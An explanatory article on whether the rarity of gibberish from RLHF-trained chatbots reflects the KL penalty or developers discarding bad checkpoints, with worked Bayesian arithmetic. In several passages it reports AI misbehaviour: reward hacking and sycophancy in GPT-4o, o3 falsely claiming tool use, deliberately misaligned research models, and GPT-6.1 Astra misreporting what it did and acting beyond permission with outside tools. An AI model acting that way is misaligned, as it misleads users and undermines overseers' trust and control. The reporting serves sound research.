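# Human review of RLHF checkpoints and what the rarity of degenerate outputs shows

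## RLHF checkpoints and the survivorship argument

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. People compare texts that a model has written, a second model learns to predict which text they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to write text that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 RLHF had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, and names GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it.

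The scoring model only approximates human judgement, and training can find text that scores well and reads badly. In the worst cases the text is gibberish. People who use released chatbots rarely see gibberish, and there are at least two possible reasons. Safeguards inside the training process may prevent it. Or developers may read samples during training and throw away the models that produce it, so that the public sees only the ones that passed. Anyone who credits the training safeguards without checking for this risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a selection. (Investors make the same error when they estimate the average return of investment funds from the funds that are still open.)

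### From human comparisons to saved checkpoints

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a language model they had fine-tuned on summaries written by people. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current model and the original poster, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

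Next they trained a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person. It takes a post x and a summary y and returns one number, r(x, y). Training raises the score of the summary that the labeller chose relative to the score of the other one, by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 2 points above another, the reward model's estimate is that a person would choose it 88% of the time.

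They trained the policy only after that. The policy is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing text. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons from the improved policy and repeat the process.

People read very little of what the policy writes while it trains. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained policies for two million episodes of one text each, using at most 60,000 human labels.

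A run is one execution of training with given settings and a given random seed. During a run, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, which they can test, resume training from or release. Runs with the same settings can produce different policies. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies trained with different seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the starting model, and they attributed one policy's poor performance to randomness in training. Developers can choose among the results partly by measurement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that researchers compare how far the model has moved in different runs, because a very large movement can indicate a bug or a broken model. Developers can also use human review, in which people read a checkpoint's outputs and decide whether to keep it, continue training it or discard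 it. Ziegler and colleagues routinely checked their models by labelling outputs themselves.

### The penalised reward

Training does not usually maximise the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that the policy trained to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y in answer to x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, from which RLHF started. The fraction is how many times more probable the text has become. Its logarithm is zero where training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would seldom write. The coefficient β sets how much is deducted per unit of the logarithm. The logarithm's average over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference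 model, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and practitioners call the deduction the KL penalty. Implementations often apply it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and add the reward model's score at the end of the text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03, allowed up to 75 tokens, and scaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the policy has become almost certain to write 75 tokens of nonsense, each of which had a one-in-a-thousand chance under the reference model. The logarithm is about 518 and the deduction about 15.5, so the nonsense is worth writing only if the reward model scores it more than fifteen standard deviations above an ordinary summary. If the policy instead writes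 an ordinary summary but adds a flattering phrase of five tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance under the reference model, the deduction is about 0.35. These probabilities are invented, but in general the deduction is much larger for wholesale nonsense than for a small fluent change.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained, where the reward scores are more likely to be meaningful. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

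They also give an exact formula for the policy that would maximise the penalised reward. It assigns each text a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), so the score scales the reference model's probability for that text up or down.

### Degenerate text and fluent adversarial text

A reward-model exploit is an output that the reward model scores highly but people judge to be bad. Some exploits are much easier to see than others.

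Degenerate text is the easiest failure to see, because the output collapses into repetition, gibberish or one theme whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. The reward in this test came from a classifier of Amazon reviews instead of human labellers. For a passage about a woman's love for a man, the policy produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and a second sample for the same passage was nearly identical. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, the policy still produced nonsense.

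Stiennon and colleagues printed samples that are less degenerate, from a policy they had deliberately over-optimised against an early reward model. The policy summarised a post about a colleague who watches Netflix all day with "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", followed by a string of complaints and "pls halp". Most of the printed samples end in much the same way, but each still conveys the rough gist of its post.

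Adversarial text is output whose features raise the reward model's score without serving the reader, and it can be fluent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with those words above other answers to the same problem. A single answer that mentions a goblin reads well enough, and the fault appears only across many answers. OpenAI first saw it clearly after GPT-5.1 launched, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

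### The argument

Nobody seems to have published the survivorship argument whole. Its parts are scattered through the literature, and the following version is a reconstruction.

1. Optimisation against a reward model sometimes finds exploits.
2. People who read samples from a run or checkpoint notice some of these exploits.
3. They discard the runs and checkpoints in which they notice them.
4. The public sees only what remains.
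5. Public outputs would therefore look mostly clean whether or not any one training safeguard had worked, so clean public outputs are weak evidence that it did.

The samples above and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) support Premise 1 well. The paper used reinforcement learning to generate text that state-of-the-art reward models score incorrectly. Adding such text to a reward model's training data let RLHF run for three times as many steps without signs of exploitation, which implies that conventional reward models were exploited sooner. Premise 2 requires only that reviewers catch something, and OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

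Premise 3 needs more evidence than the others, because review can end in ways other than a discard. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the company kept the model and added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. A patch like this hides the result of training from ordinary users much as a discard would. Developers also select checkpoints without reading for exploits. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert says the team behind the open model Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over ones that did best on chat benchmarks.

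Premise 4 is nearly true of products but less true of research. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, chose to publish the gibberish quoted above.

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If reviewers catch nearly all gibberish, clean public outputs are about as likely with a useless KL penalty as with an excellent one. If reviewers catch little, or if very few runs fail in ways they could catch, clean outputs keep most of their value as evidence that the penalty works. The argument's premises establish the direction of this bias but not its size.

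The mix of faults in released models does not show whether human review or the KL penalty keeps degenerate outputs rare. Flattery and verbal tics reach the public, but gibberish rarely does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything a user claimed, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics, although expert testers had said that the model "felt off". Human review would be expected to produce this mix of faults, since a reader spots gibberish at a glance but can easily miss a slight excess of flattery. The KL penalty would be expected to produce it too, since the penalty is far larger for nonsense than for a fluent phrase.

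Explanations of why RLHF leaves models coherent tend to credit the training. Casper and colleagues write that without a KL penalty, language models often learn to output nonsensical text. Lambert's lecture calls the penalty "the main lever in practice" against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where higher scores mean better output. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also credits the penalty with preventing collapse, and interprets RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference in which the reference model supplies the prior, the probabilities held before seeing evidence. On that reading, much of the credit belongs to pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text that made the reference model fluent. Text that the reference model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is enormous.

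Whether such scores occur depends on the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not vanishingly rare, some policies can get unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from. The open-source reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, for which the penalty can work. Clean outputs might therefore be partly due to the reward models in use happening to have light-tailed errors. Fresh labels may also help. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually deal with unreliable scores by collecting new comparisons after some policy training. People read the policy's outputs at that stage, but their comparisons are used to correct the reward model, which doesn't require discarding any checkpoints.

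The survivorship argument does not refute any of these claims. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies with and without the penalty in one study, and the gibberish appeared when they removed it. This is good evidence that the penalty can prevent gibberish, and it does not depend on how clean the outputs of released chatbots look. However, the study cannot show how much of that cleanliness is due to the penalty, and neither can the chatbots' outputs.

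### Whether a release is safe and what training tends to produce

People who use the survivorship argument can easily confuse two questions. Suppose a company trains ten policies with the same settings, reads samples from each, discards three that produce gibberish, and releases one of the other seven.

For the safety of the released system, the company's review counts as a safeguard like any other. Casper and colleagues argue that no single layer of protection is enough and recommend several that fail in different ways. A person who reads samples is one such layer. Users of the released policy get coherent text, and it makes no difference to them that a reviewer, rather than the coefficient β, removed the degenerate policies. They do have reason to ask how independent the review is, because reward models learn from human approval and reviewers also judge by it, so both may pass the same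 bad output. Casper and colleagues make this point about testing reward models, where they expect failures in training and evaluation to be correlated.

The three discarded policies are the most informative of the ten about what training tends to produce, and review biases the evidence on that question by removing them from view. The question matters to a researcher who copies the company's settings, and to a developer who plans to let training run longer or with nobody reading the samples. Both need the results of all ten runs, so the company has to keep a discard record, a log of which runs and checkpoints it dropped and why.

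The absence of babbling in released chatbots doesn't show that the KL penalty works, because developers discard bad checkpoints before release. Nor does the discarding show that the chatbots are unsafe, since it is part of what makes them safer. If review stops, for instance because a developer automates the choice of checkpoint or produces more checkpoints than people can read, the chatbots that users get will reflect whatever training tends to produce.

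## Tracing where checkpoints are reviewed and discarded

The survivorship argument depends on people discarding the runs and checkpoints in which they notice faults. They would do this inside companies and research teams, so outsiders have to infer it from papers, company posts and news reports. Those sources describe several points between the first training step and publication at which somebody can drop a checkpoint. At some of these points a person reads the policy's outputs, while at others the person who decides may see only a score.

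### While the policy trains

Labellers are usually the first people to read a policy's outputs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which summarises the company's experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, describes the process for the summarisation tasks. The team collected samples throughout training, and labellers picked the best of four. A label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had written the text, so people were reading fairly recent output until the run ended.

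Picking the best of four summaries doesn't amount to reviewing a checkpoint, because a labeller who sees four bad summaries picks the least bad one and training continues. OpenAI also reports that it often failed to detect drops in label quality until training runs were complete, and that it planned to switch to alternating between training and collecting labels in large batches.

On a later OpenAI project, labellers read less text from policies trained with reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Most of the responses came from supervised policies, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people, and only some came from the reinforcement learning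 policies. The supervised policies had not been trained against a reward model, so most of the responses the contractors read were unlikely to contain reward-model exploits.

When evaluating outputs, the contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made up facts, contained violence or gave harmful advice. None of the questions was about gibberish. A contractor who came across some would presumably have given it a low rating or marked it as failing to follow the instruction, and averaging would then hide either judgment.

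According to the paper, the contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Those figures would be much the same whether or not one checkpoint had started producing incoherent text halfway through a run.

### When developers compare settings

Developers seldom know in advance which settings will work, so they train several versions and keep one. The InstructGPT team searched for good learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. For its supervised models, it tried seven learning rates at each of the two smaller sizes and five at the largest. For the models that reinforcement learning would start from, it tried five at each of the two smaller sizes and three at the largest. If each learning rate took one run, the team did 32 runs and discarded 26 to keep six models. It probably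 discarded more, because it also searched over how long to train the supervised models.

The team kept the supervised models that scored best with the reward model and the starting models with low prediction error on data held back from training, so no one needed to read any text to make these choices. These were supervised runs, so dropping them hid no reward-model exploits. They do show that dropping a run is ordinary engineering, and that a paper can account for 26 dropped runs in a few sentences of an appendix.

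The team also compared settings for the reinforcement learning. Its first policies had become worse at some public benchmarks, so it tried mixing the original pretraining data back into training and strengthening the KL penalty. With enough pretraining data, the smallest model recovered on the two benchmarks used for the comparison and lost very little reward. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the benchmark scores, so the team preferred the pretraining mix and trained with β at 0.02. The paper plots benchmark scores and reward for the rejected settings, which shows that they scored worse but not whether their text had become strange.

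Changes to a commercial model can pass review individually but still cause problems when combined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, when updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, staff often tested many small changes to the training process independently, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. Each change in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. Users learn about the combined model if it ships, but they cannot find out which small changes staff tried and dropped.

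### When developers pick a checkpoint

Some papers state a rule for choosing which of a run's checkpoints to keep. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open models, covers five rounds of RLHF, each with several model variants. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) covers models at OpenAI that the team deliberately trained to misbehave. The InstructGPT paper gives a rule for two comparison models, made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The table adds Lambert's account of Olmo 3.

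| Models | What the developers chose between | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised models | Learning rates and lengths of training | Reward-model score on held-out prompts |
| FLAN and T0 comparison models | Two runs each, and the checkpoints within them | Reward-model score on held-out prompts |
| Llama 2-Chat | Several variants in each of five rounds | Improvement in reward-model score, as a first step |
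| Olmo 3 | Checkpoints with different strengths | Mathematics, coding and reasoning scores |
| Deliberately misaligned models, supervised | Checkpoints within a run | An earlier checkpoint if the model was very incoherent |
| Deliberately misaligned models, reinforcement learning | Checkpoints within a run | The last checkpoint below a limit on incoherence |

The InstructGPT policies themselves are not in the table because the team trained all of them for a fixed 256,000 episodes. Following that rule also doesn't require anyone to read samples.

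The reward model's score is the most common criterion here. *Llama 2* calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it is not always scalable, so the team looked at reward-model scores first to save money and move faster. The InstructGPT team had evidence that the score was informative. Its supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data by the usual measure, prediction error, but further training kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings. The team therefore trained for 16 passes and relied on the reward model's score rather than prediction error.

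That evidence comes from models that had not trained against the reward model. Once a policy has trained against it, a high score may reflect good text or a successful exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful readers would give a run's earlier checkpoint 1.0 and its later one 0.6 on the reward model's scale. The reward model overestimates the earlier checkpoint by 0.1 and the later one, which has begun to exploit it, by 0.8. The scores are then 1.1 and 1.4, and a developer who goes by the score keeps the worse checkpoint. The Llama 2 team found its reward models well calibrated against human preferences overall, but conceded that they might be biased in favour of its own model. When the team used GPT-4 as the judge instead, Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

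This matters for the survivorship argument because a developer who selects by reward-model score does not filter out reward-model exploits and may even favour them. If such a developer publishes clean text, the selection rule is a poor explanation of why it is clean. The rule would still remove runs that break down into nonsense without earning any reward.

Wang and colleagues used a rule aimed at degenerate text itself. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For supervised training, they wrote in their appendix, "If models are very incoherent, we pick earlier checkpoints." In reinforcement learning, the policies rewarded for bad advice became more misaligned and more incoherent as training went on. The team therefore reported the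 last checkpoint at which garbled and off-topic answers stayed under 5% and a broader count, which also included refusals and absurd or satirical answers, stayed under 15%.

Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. Its instructions were to mark an answer incoherent if it contained scrambled or invented words or nonsensical repetition, but to forgive one or two mistakes. The team read samples for a different purpose. Before calling a model misaligned, it checked by hand that most of the high-scoring answers were malicious.

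Wang and colleagues justify the limit by writing that realistically no developer would use a model whose answers were mostly incoherent or irrelevant. Because they work at a large developer, their statement about what developers find acceptable is useful evidence for Premise 3. However, it covers only extreme cases. A model that gives one incoherent answer in a hundred is far from mostly incoherent, and it would also pass the 5% limit.

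The paper also shows how much such a rule can change a result. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, much of it harmless, some of the resulting models appeared moderately to highly misaligned, but they were also very incoherent. With the limit in place, misalignment fell below 1% for all of these datasets. A reader who saw only the selected checkpoints would conclude that training on this material does almost nothing, and would miss the models that produce garbled text, some of it nasty, after as few as five or ten training steps. The paper reports the results both with and without the limit, so readers can see the difference.

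The team also filtered individual answers. If a model gave a garbled, off-topic, absurd or refusing answer, the team drew another one before computing the misalignment score, because it wanted the score to count only malicious answers. That is reasonable for a study of malice, but gibberish could affect the main results only if both filters missed it. The study also differs from ordinary RLHF. The team misaligned the models on purpose, and the reward in the reinforcement learning came from a prompted language model instead of a model trained on human comparisons.

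### When experts and users try a candidate

A company usually checks more than a score before it releases a policy. OpenAI described its process for ChatGPT models in May 2025. Each candidate went through automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also spent significant time talking to the model, in sessions that the company informally called "vibe checks". The experts were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Relying partly on judgement and taste, they looked for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. A candidate that produced gibberish with any frequency would be very unlikely to pass such a session.

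OpenAI ran safety tests at the same time, and the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but had used those results more to track overall progress than to stop a release. For its most advanced models and for products that brought new risks, it used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately attack the system to find weaknesses.

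If a candidate looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the existing model. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These are totals over many conversations, so a fault that is rare or that users enjoy can pass without anyone at the company reading an example of it.

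Before May 2025, the vibe checks were advisory, so OpenAI could release a model even after a tester noticed it behaving oddly. It released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts because users in the trial had liked it. After withdrawing the update, the company committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative or the trial results looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to testing some models and giving feedback before launch. If OpenAI has kept its commitment to block launches on these grounds, Premise 3 may hold more firmly for its later models than for its earlier ones.

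The public learns about checkpoint review mainly from the checkpoints that pass it. OpenAI publishes reports called system cards for big launches, and it admitted that its release notes for smaller updates had included too little information. Its post mentions five major updates to GPT-4o released in about a year but gives no figure for the candidates that failed.

### When authors choose examples for a paper

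Many readers never use the model a paper describes and judge it by the printed samples. The InstructGPT paper states beside its examples that its authors chose the prompts to illustrate certain behaviours but did not choose among the outputs. OpenAI also released samples from its models on all the public benchmarks that involve writing text.

The authors chose some of those prompts to show mistakes. One asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and InstructGPT answers that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The answer is fluent nonsense. The authors clearly don't hide every failure, but they do pick instructive ones, and an answer that repeated a single word forty times would be less instructive.

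Researchers may print the first answer that a policy gives, as the InstructGPT paper in effect promises, but they may have chosen that policy after many comparisons. A statement that nobody cherry-picked the outputs covers only the last choice, not the earlier choice of policy.

Degenerate text can show up as a low score in a paper's tables even when the printed examples don't include it. In a test of toxic language, the InstructGPT team found that its supervised comparison model was the least toxic of its models but also the least preferred, and labellers judged its text to be the least natural continuation of the prompt. The paper suggests that the model may have been writing very short or degenerate responses, which a reader could not have learned from the printed examples. The model had not been through RLHF, so this result is not evidence about reward-model exploits.

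### Rejected runs that became public

Developers have made a few failed runs public. The cases differ in the kind of fault, who found it, and how outsiders learned of it.

The sign-flip bug occurred in OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2, when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

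The text had narrowed to a single kind of content, but it stayed fluent. The faulty code trained the policy to produce text that people judged bad and the reward model scored low, so this was not a reward-model exploit. The public knows about the run because the researchers described it themselves. They also suggested a remedy based on the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. OpenAI thought that something similar could have let any labeller halt the run, which the labellers evidently had no power to do.

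According to a forum account, another OpenAI policy produced text that ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Researchers had trained it for positive sentiment and accidentally over-optimised it against the model that scored the sentiment. The story usually reached the wedding plausibly, though at least once the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. One suggested explanation is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor and its predictions were more confident for weddings than for other happy events, so a wedding was the best-scoring ending for any story.

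The wedding policy counts as degenerate because one theme took over whatever the prompt was, but a reviewer could easily miss it. Someone who read one sample would find a coherent story with a cheerful ending, and would need several samples from unrelated prompts to notice the problem. The case is weaker evidence than the sign-flip bug, which the researchers documented in their own publication.

Wang and colleagues describe a less dramatic failure in their appendix. One of their reinforcement-learning runs, which rewarded OpenAI's small model o3-mini for incorrect health advice, "collapsed". The model never earned much reward and never became misaligned. They don't say whether it wrote gibberish, repeated itself or gave ordinary answers that the grader scored poorly. They picked a checkpoint arbitrarily and kept the run in their results.

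Wang and colleagues also mention a fault that other researchers had found in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model would confidently answer questions that it could only have answered with tools it did not have. These researchers suspected that the fault came partly from training that rewarded only final results and from the model's exploitation of flaws in the reward. The answers were fluent but dishonest, and the fault became known because outsiders had access to the model before its release. The case does not clearly show that a checkpoint was discarded, since a company can find a fault in an early version and still release something very similar.

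The most prominent rejected model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but withheld in late September. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report based at least partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

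The faults were in what the model did and how it reported its actions, not in degenerate text. OpenAI found them in internal tests, including tests of how well the model followed instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up on them. Someone reading samples of its writing would probably have preferred it to the model already on sale.

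Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will reuse the rejected model's base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults, and apply further reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. If that works, users will get a model built on the same base with the faults trained out. Until OpenAI publishes the cause, nobody outside the company can say whether the faults began with a reward that favoured them. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which would fit a reward that pushed too hard for finished tasks, but also other explanations.

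### Weighing the known cases

These cases prove that developers sometimes reject models they have trained, but we can't tell how often, because nobody has published the total number of runs. The sign-flip run and the wedding policy could be two bad failures among twenty runs, a rate of one in ten, or among two thousand, a rate of one in a thousand.

Even if developers published the number of runs they discard, it would support the survivorship argument only if they also gave the reason for each discard. The InstructGPT team dropped about 26 supervised runs because other learning rates gave better numbers, and there is no reason to think any of them produced nonsense. A company could discard nine runs out of ten without having seen any gibberish.

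Among the rejected runs whose outputs anyone has described, only the wedding policy was clearly degenerate. A skeptic could argue that if developers were constantly discarding babbling models, one might expect more stories about them. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this view. Their limit on incoherence made no difference to the models they trained on bad advice or trained to cheat on programming tasks, because those models were already coherent enough. But most of those were supervised models, and the team did apply the limit to its reinforcement-learning runs.

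Someone who accepts the argument can reply that developers consider gibberish too ordinary to write about. OpenAI's account of the sign-flip bug partly supports this. The researchers expected a reversed reward to produce incoherent text, and they found the bug remarkable because it produced something else. If it had produced the usual nonsense, they might have fixed the code and never mentioned it. Wang and colleagues are similarly matter-of-fact about picking earlier checkpoints, which they mention in a single sentence.

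Vivid failures, then, probably reach the public more readily than dull ones. The sign-flip bug got its own passage in a company post, and people still retell the wedding story years later, but the collapsed health run got one line in an appendix. If so, the known cases would understate how many runs fail, because most dull failures go unreported, and would lead readers to expect failed runs to be stranger than they typically are.

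Companies can have other reasons to publicise some discards more than others. Withholding a model because it failed safety tests can make a company look responsible, and Pearl gives OpenAI credit for not shipping a faulty product. A company gains much less by announcing that a run diverged because the learning rate was too high. GPT-6.1 Astra also had a planned release date, so OpenAI would have had to explain its absence, whereas a researcher can drop a checkpoint months before any launch without a public explanation.

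Developers do not always discard a checkpoint when they notice a fault, as the GPT-4o update and the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed. Both faults were mild enough in any single answer for the company to tolerate at first, whereas gibberish is too severe to tolerate. Developers plausibly discard most of the checkpoints they notice producing gibberish and a smaller share of those they notice flattering users, but the published cases are too few to measure either share.

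## Calculating how much review changes the observed rate

Nobody has published how often developers discard checkpoints for producing gibberish, but arithmetic can show how much those discards would change the observed rate of degenerate checkpoints. Let q be the share of checkpoints that are degenerate before review, d the share of those that reviewers discard, and f the share of sound checkpoints that reviewers discard by mistake. The values below are invented.

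### The share of degenerate checkpoints among survivors

Of all the checkpoints that reach review, a share q(1 − d) are degenerate and pass anyway, while a share (1 − q)(1 − f) are sound and pass. The share of survivors that are degenerate is therefore

q(1 − d) / [ q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f) ]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, where the evidence is that a checkpoint passed review.

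Suppose reviewers catch 95% of degenerate checkpoints and wrongly discard 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that 40% of checkpoints are degenerate without an effective training safeguard. Out of 100 checkpoints, 2 of the 40 degenerate ones and 54 of the 60 sound ones pass review, so 2 of the 56 that pass, or 3.6%, are degenerate. If an effective safeguard lowers the share of degenerate checkpoints before review to 5%, then 0.29% of those that pass the same reviewers are degenerate.

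The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Review multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is degenerate by (1 − d)/(1 − f), whatever the value of q. In this example, that factor is one-eighteenth. A checkpoint that passes review is still about 12 times as likely to be degenerate without the safeguard as with it. But 3.6% and 0.29% are both so low that someone who looks at a handful of releases will probably see no degenerate ones in either case.

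### What ten clean releases are worth

If a company releases ten checkpoints from independent runs, the probability that none is degenerate is 0.964 to the tenth power, or about 70%, without the safeguard and about 97% with it. Ten clean releases are therefore about 1.4 times as likely with the safeguard as without it. After seeing them, someone who had thought the safeguard was as likely to work as not should put the probability that it works at 58%.

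Ten clean runs that nobody had reviewed would be much better evidence. The probability of ten clean runs in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%, without the safeguard and 60% with it, a ratio of about 99 to 1. The company would need about 137 clean releases after review for equally strong evidence.

A degenerate release would give outsiders far more evidence about whether the safeguard works than a clean one would. It would favour the hypothesis that the safeguard doesn't work by about 12 to 1, because such a release is about 12 times as likely without the safeguard.

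These results depend heavily on d. The table keeps f at 10% and changes only how many degenerate checkpoints the reviewers catch.

| Degenerate checkpoints caught | Degenerate share of survivors, no safeguard | Degenerate share of survivors, with safeguard | Ten clean releases favour the safeguard by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40% | 5% | 99 to 1 |
| 50% | 27% | 2.8% | 18 to 1 |
| 80% | 13% | 1.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
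| 90% | 6.9% | 0.58% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 95% | 3.6% | 0.29% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.74% | 0.06% | 1.07 to 1 |

If reviewers catch half of the degenerate checkpoints, the public record remains fairly informative, but it loses most of its value once they catch 80% or more. The survivorship argument therefore requires reviewers to be good at spotting degenerate checkpoints, as well as willing to discard them. Wrongly discarding sound checkpoints matters less. If reviewers discarded half of the sound checkpoints instead of a tenth, the degenerate share of survivors without the safeguard would rise from 3.6% to about 6%.

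The calculation also treats the ten runs as independent, but runs at one company seldom are, because they often share code, data and a reward model. A fault in one model can also pass to its successor. OpenAI explains that text a model writes during reinforcement learning can end up in the supervised training data of later models, and it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5.

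If the ten unreviewed runs have so much in common that either all of them are degenerate or none is, ten clean runs count as one observation and favour the safeguard by only 1.6 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. If they form five unrelated pairs, the ratio is about 10 to 1. Similarity also weakens the evidence from reviewed releases. If all ten are light revisions of a single checkpoint that passed review, they favour the safeguard by about 1.03 to 1.

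Dependence can also weaken the survivorship argument. If one bad setting ruins every run, reviewers have no sound checkpoint to keep, and the developer must repair the training before releasing anything. The clean release is then due to the repair, although reading samples may have shown the developer that the training needed it.

### What the discards would add

Review moves evidence from the released checkpoints to the discarded ones. In the original example, reviewers discard 44 of every 100 checkpoints without the safeguard and about 14 with it. To get ten releases, the company would need about 18 runs without the safeguard and 12 with it, so outsiders could learn something from the number of runs alone.

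They would learn more from the reasons for the discards. Without the safeguard, 38 of the 44 discarded checkpoints are degenerate. With it, only about 5 of the 14 are, and the rest are sound checkpoints that reviewers dropped by mistake. Total discards differ by a factor of three between the two cases, but degenerate discards differ by a factor of eight, the same as q.

Even a short record would be useful. If the company disclosed that reviewers had discarded one of its ten runs, that record would favour the safeguard by about 15 to 1. If they had discarded four, it would count against the safeguard by about 7 to 1. Both ratios assume that outsiders know d and f, which a real test would have to measure.

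Statisticians faced the same difficulty in the Second World War, when they had to work out the weak points of military planes from those that returned. Abraham Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, gives a hypothetical mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return, 240 of them without a hit. The returning planes have 78 hits on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. These counts omit hits on the 41 lost planes, so they can't show by themselves that the fuselage needs more protection.

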